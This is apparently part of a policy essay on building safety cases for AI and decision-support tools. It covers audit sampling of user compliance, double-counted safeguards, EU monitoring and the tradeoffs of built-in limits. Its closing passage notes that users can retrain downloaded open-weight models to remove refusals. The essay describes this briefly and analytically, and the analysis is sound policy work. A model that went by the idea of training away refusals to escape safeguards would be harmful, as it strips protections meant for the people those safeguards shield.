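Suppose one use in ten is hard. In easy cases, the tool leads to 0.5 serious errors per 10,000 uses when people comply and 10 when they don't. In hard cases, the figures are 5.5 and 110. The averages are still 1 and 20, so a vendor that looked only at averages would see no difference from the first example. The table shows what happens if overall compliance stays at 90%.

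| Where people depart from the instruction | Serious errors per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|
| Only in easy cases | 1.95 |
| Equally often in easy and hard cases | 2.9 |
| Half of all departures in hard cases | 6.7 |
| Only in hard cases | 11.45 |

In the last row, people follow the instruction in every easy case and in no hard one. The tool then causes almost four times as many serious errors as it would if the lapses were spread evenly, although an auditor would find the same 90% compliance. Lapses can also cluster in the easy cases, which reduces serious errors, as when a programmer skims an agent's harmless commands but studies the dangerous ones.

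A single compliance rate is therefore not enough to estimate the risk. In this example, each departure in a hard case adds 11 times as much risk as one in an easy case, so an auditor with limited time should read a larger share of the hard cases.

### Counting an instruction in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Companies in industries such as nuclear power and railways write safety cases for regulators. The setting matters because a vendor may be able to show that its software is accurate, but usually can't show on its own that a hospital it has never visited follows the manual.

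A simple way to begin is to calculate the risk as if nobody followed the instruction. If that risk, 20 serious errors per 10,000 uses, would be acceptable, the safety case doesn't depend on the instruction, and evidence of compliance is helpful but not necessary. If only two errors would be acceptable, compliance has to be at least 94.7%, and someone has to show that it reaches that level.

Suppose an auditor picks 100 uses at random and finds three departures. A compliance rate of 97% would be good enough if it held across all uses, but with a sample this small, the true share of departures could plausibly be as high as 7.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean about 2.4 serious errors per 10,000 uses. If the auditor found 12 departures in 400 uses, the observed rate would be the same, but the upper limit would fall to about 4.8% and the error rate to about 1.9 per 10,000,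 just inside the target. These estimates again assume that departures don't cluster in hard cases, so the auditor should sample those separately.

The sample has to come from the stage at which the harm occurs. For face searches, it has to include arrests as well as search logs, because the logs would have missed what happened to the emailed result in Dillon's case.

An auditor also has to check whether staff carried out a step well, not just whether they did it. The high review rate at the University of Iowa's central office is good evidence that staff opened the exam recordings, but it isn't evidence that they judged them correctly. An auditor could test their judgement by planting errors, if reviewers didn't know which cases were tests.

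Vendors can also count the same protection twice in a safety case. If training fails to prevent a mistake 10% of the time, and human review fails to catch it 10% of the time, a vendor might multiply the two rates and claim that only 1% of mistakes get through. This is correct only if the failures are independent. If the same understaffed offices skip both the training and the review, almost 10% could get through.

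Finally, an instruction's effect can wear off, as the effect of Kentucky's bail presumption largely did. The safety case could set a date for a new audit and a compliance rate below which the deployer must stop using the tool. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale, and this monitoring could supply some of the data. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring, with a voluntary template, and could include a question about how often deployers follow each critical instruction.

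Without such evidence, a vendor can still write a safety case that holds only if the deployer follows the instruction. This is honest as long as anyone who cites the safety case also states that condition. The deployer then has to show that it meets the condition before anyone can call its use of the tool safe.

### Reasons not to build everything in

Compliance with instructions is hard to establish, but replacing every instruction with a limit in the software has drawbacks too. Limits remove discretion, and some people need staff to use it, such as the patients whose treatment the warfarin alert delayed and the clients whom OxRec scored wrongly. A wrong limit also affects every hospital that installs the software, whereas a nurse who misreads a manual endangers only her own patients. Whoever builds a limit therefore needs to test it more thoroughly than a sentence in a manual.

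Vendors also can't know local conditions. No single threshold for Epic's second sepsis model would have suited all four health systems that tested it. Epic could instead build the procedure for choosing a threshold into the software, for example by blocking alerts until the hospital enters the results of a local test. The hospital would still choose the threshold, though a hurried hospital might enter made-up results. Closer enforcement also requires the vendor to see more of what its customers do, and hospitals and police forces have good reasons to keep patients' records and criminal investigations from a software company.

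The objection is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't monitor how people use such a model, and it can't change their settings or suspend a customer. Written terms are also weak, because software projects that use a model seldom keep its AI-specific licence. A developer that wants to count its usage policy as a safeguard usually can't measure compliance.

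Some built-in safeguards remain in a model when people download it. The preamble to the EU's amending regulation lists measures against the sexual images it bans. Two of them, removing harmful material from the training data and training the model to refuse, shape the downloaded weights. The list also includes filters that check requests while the model runs and systems that detect abusive accounts, but these work reliably only while the developer controls the service. Users with enough skill can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing. The EU's ban takes some account of this, since it considers whether people can produce the images "without requiring significant technical modification", and which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the developer released the model.

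A developer of an open-weight model therefore has to do most of its safety work before release. If the model would be acceptably safe even if users ignored its usage policy and trained away its refusals, the developer can publish it without evidence that users follow the policy. If not, the developer can keep the model on its own servers, where it can enforce some of its rules and count how often people break the others.
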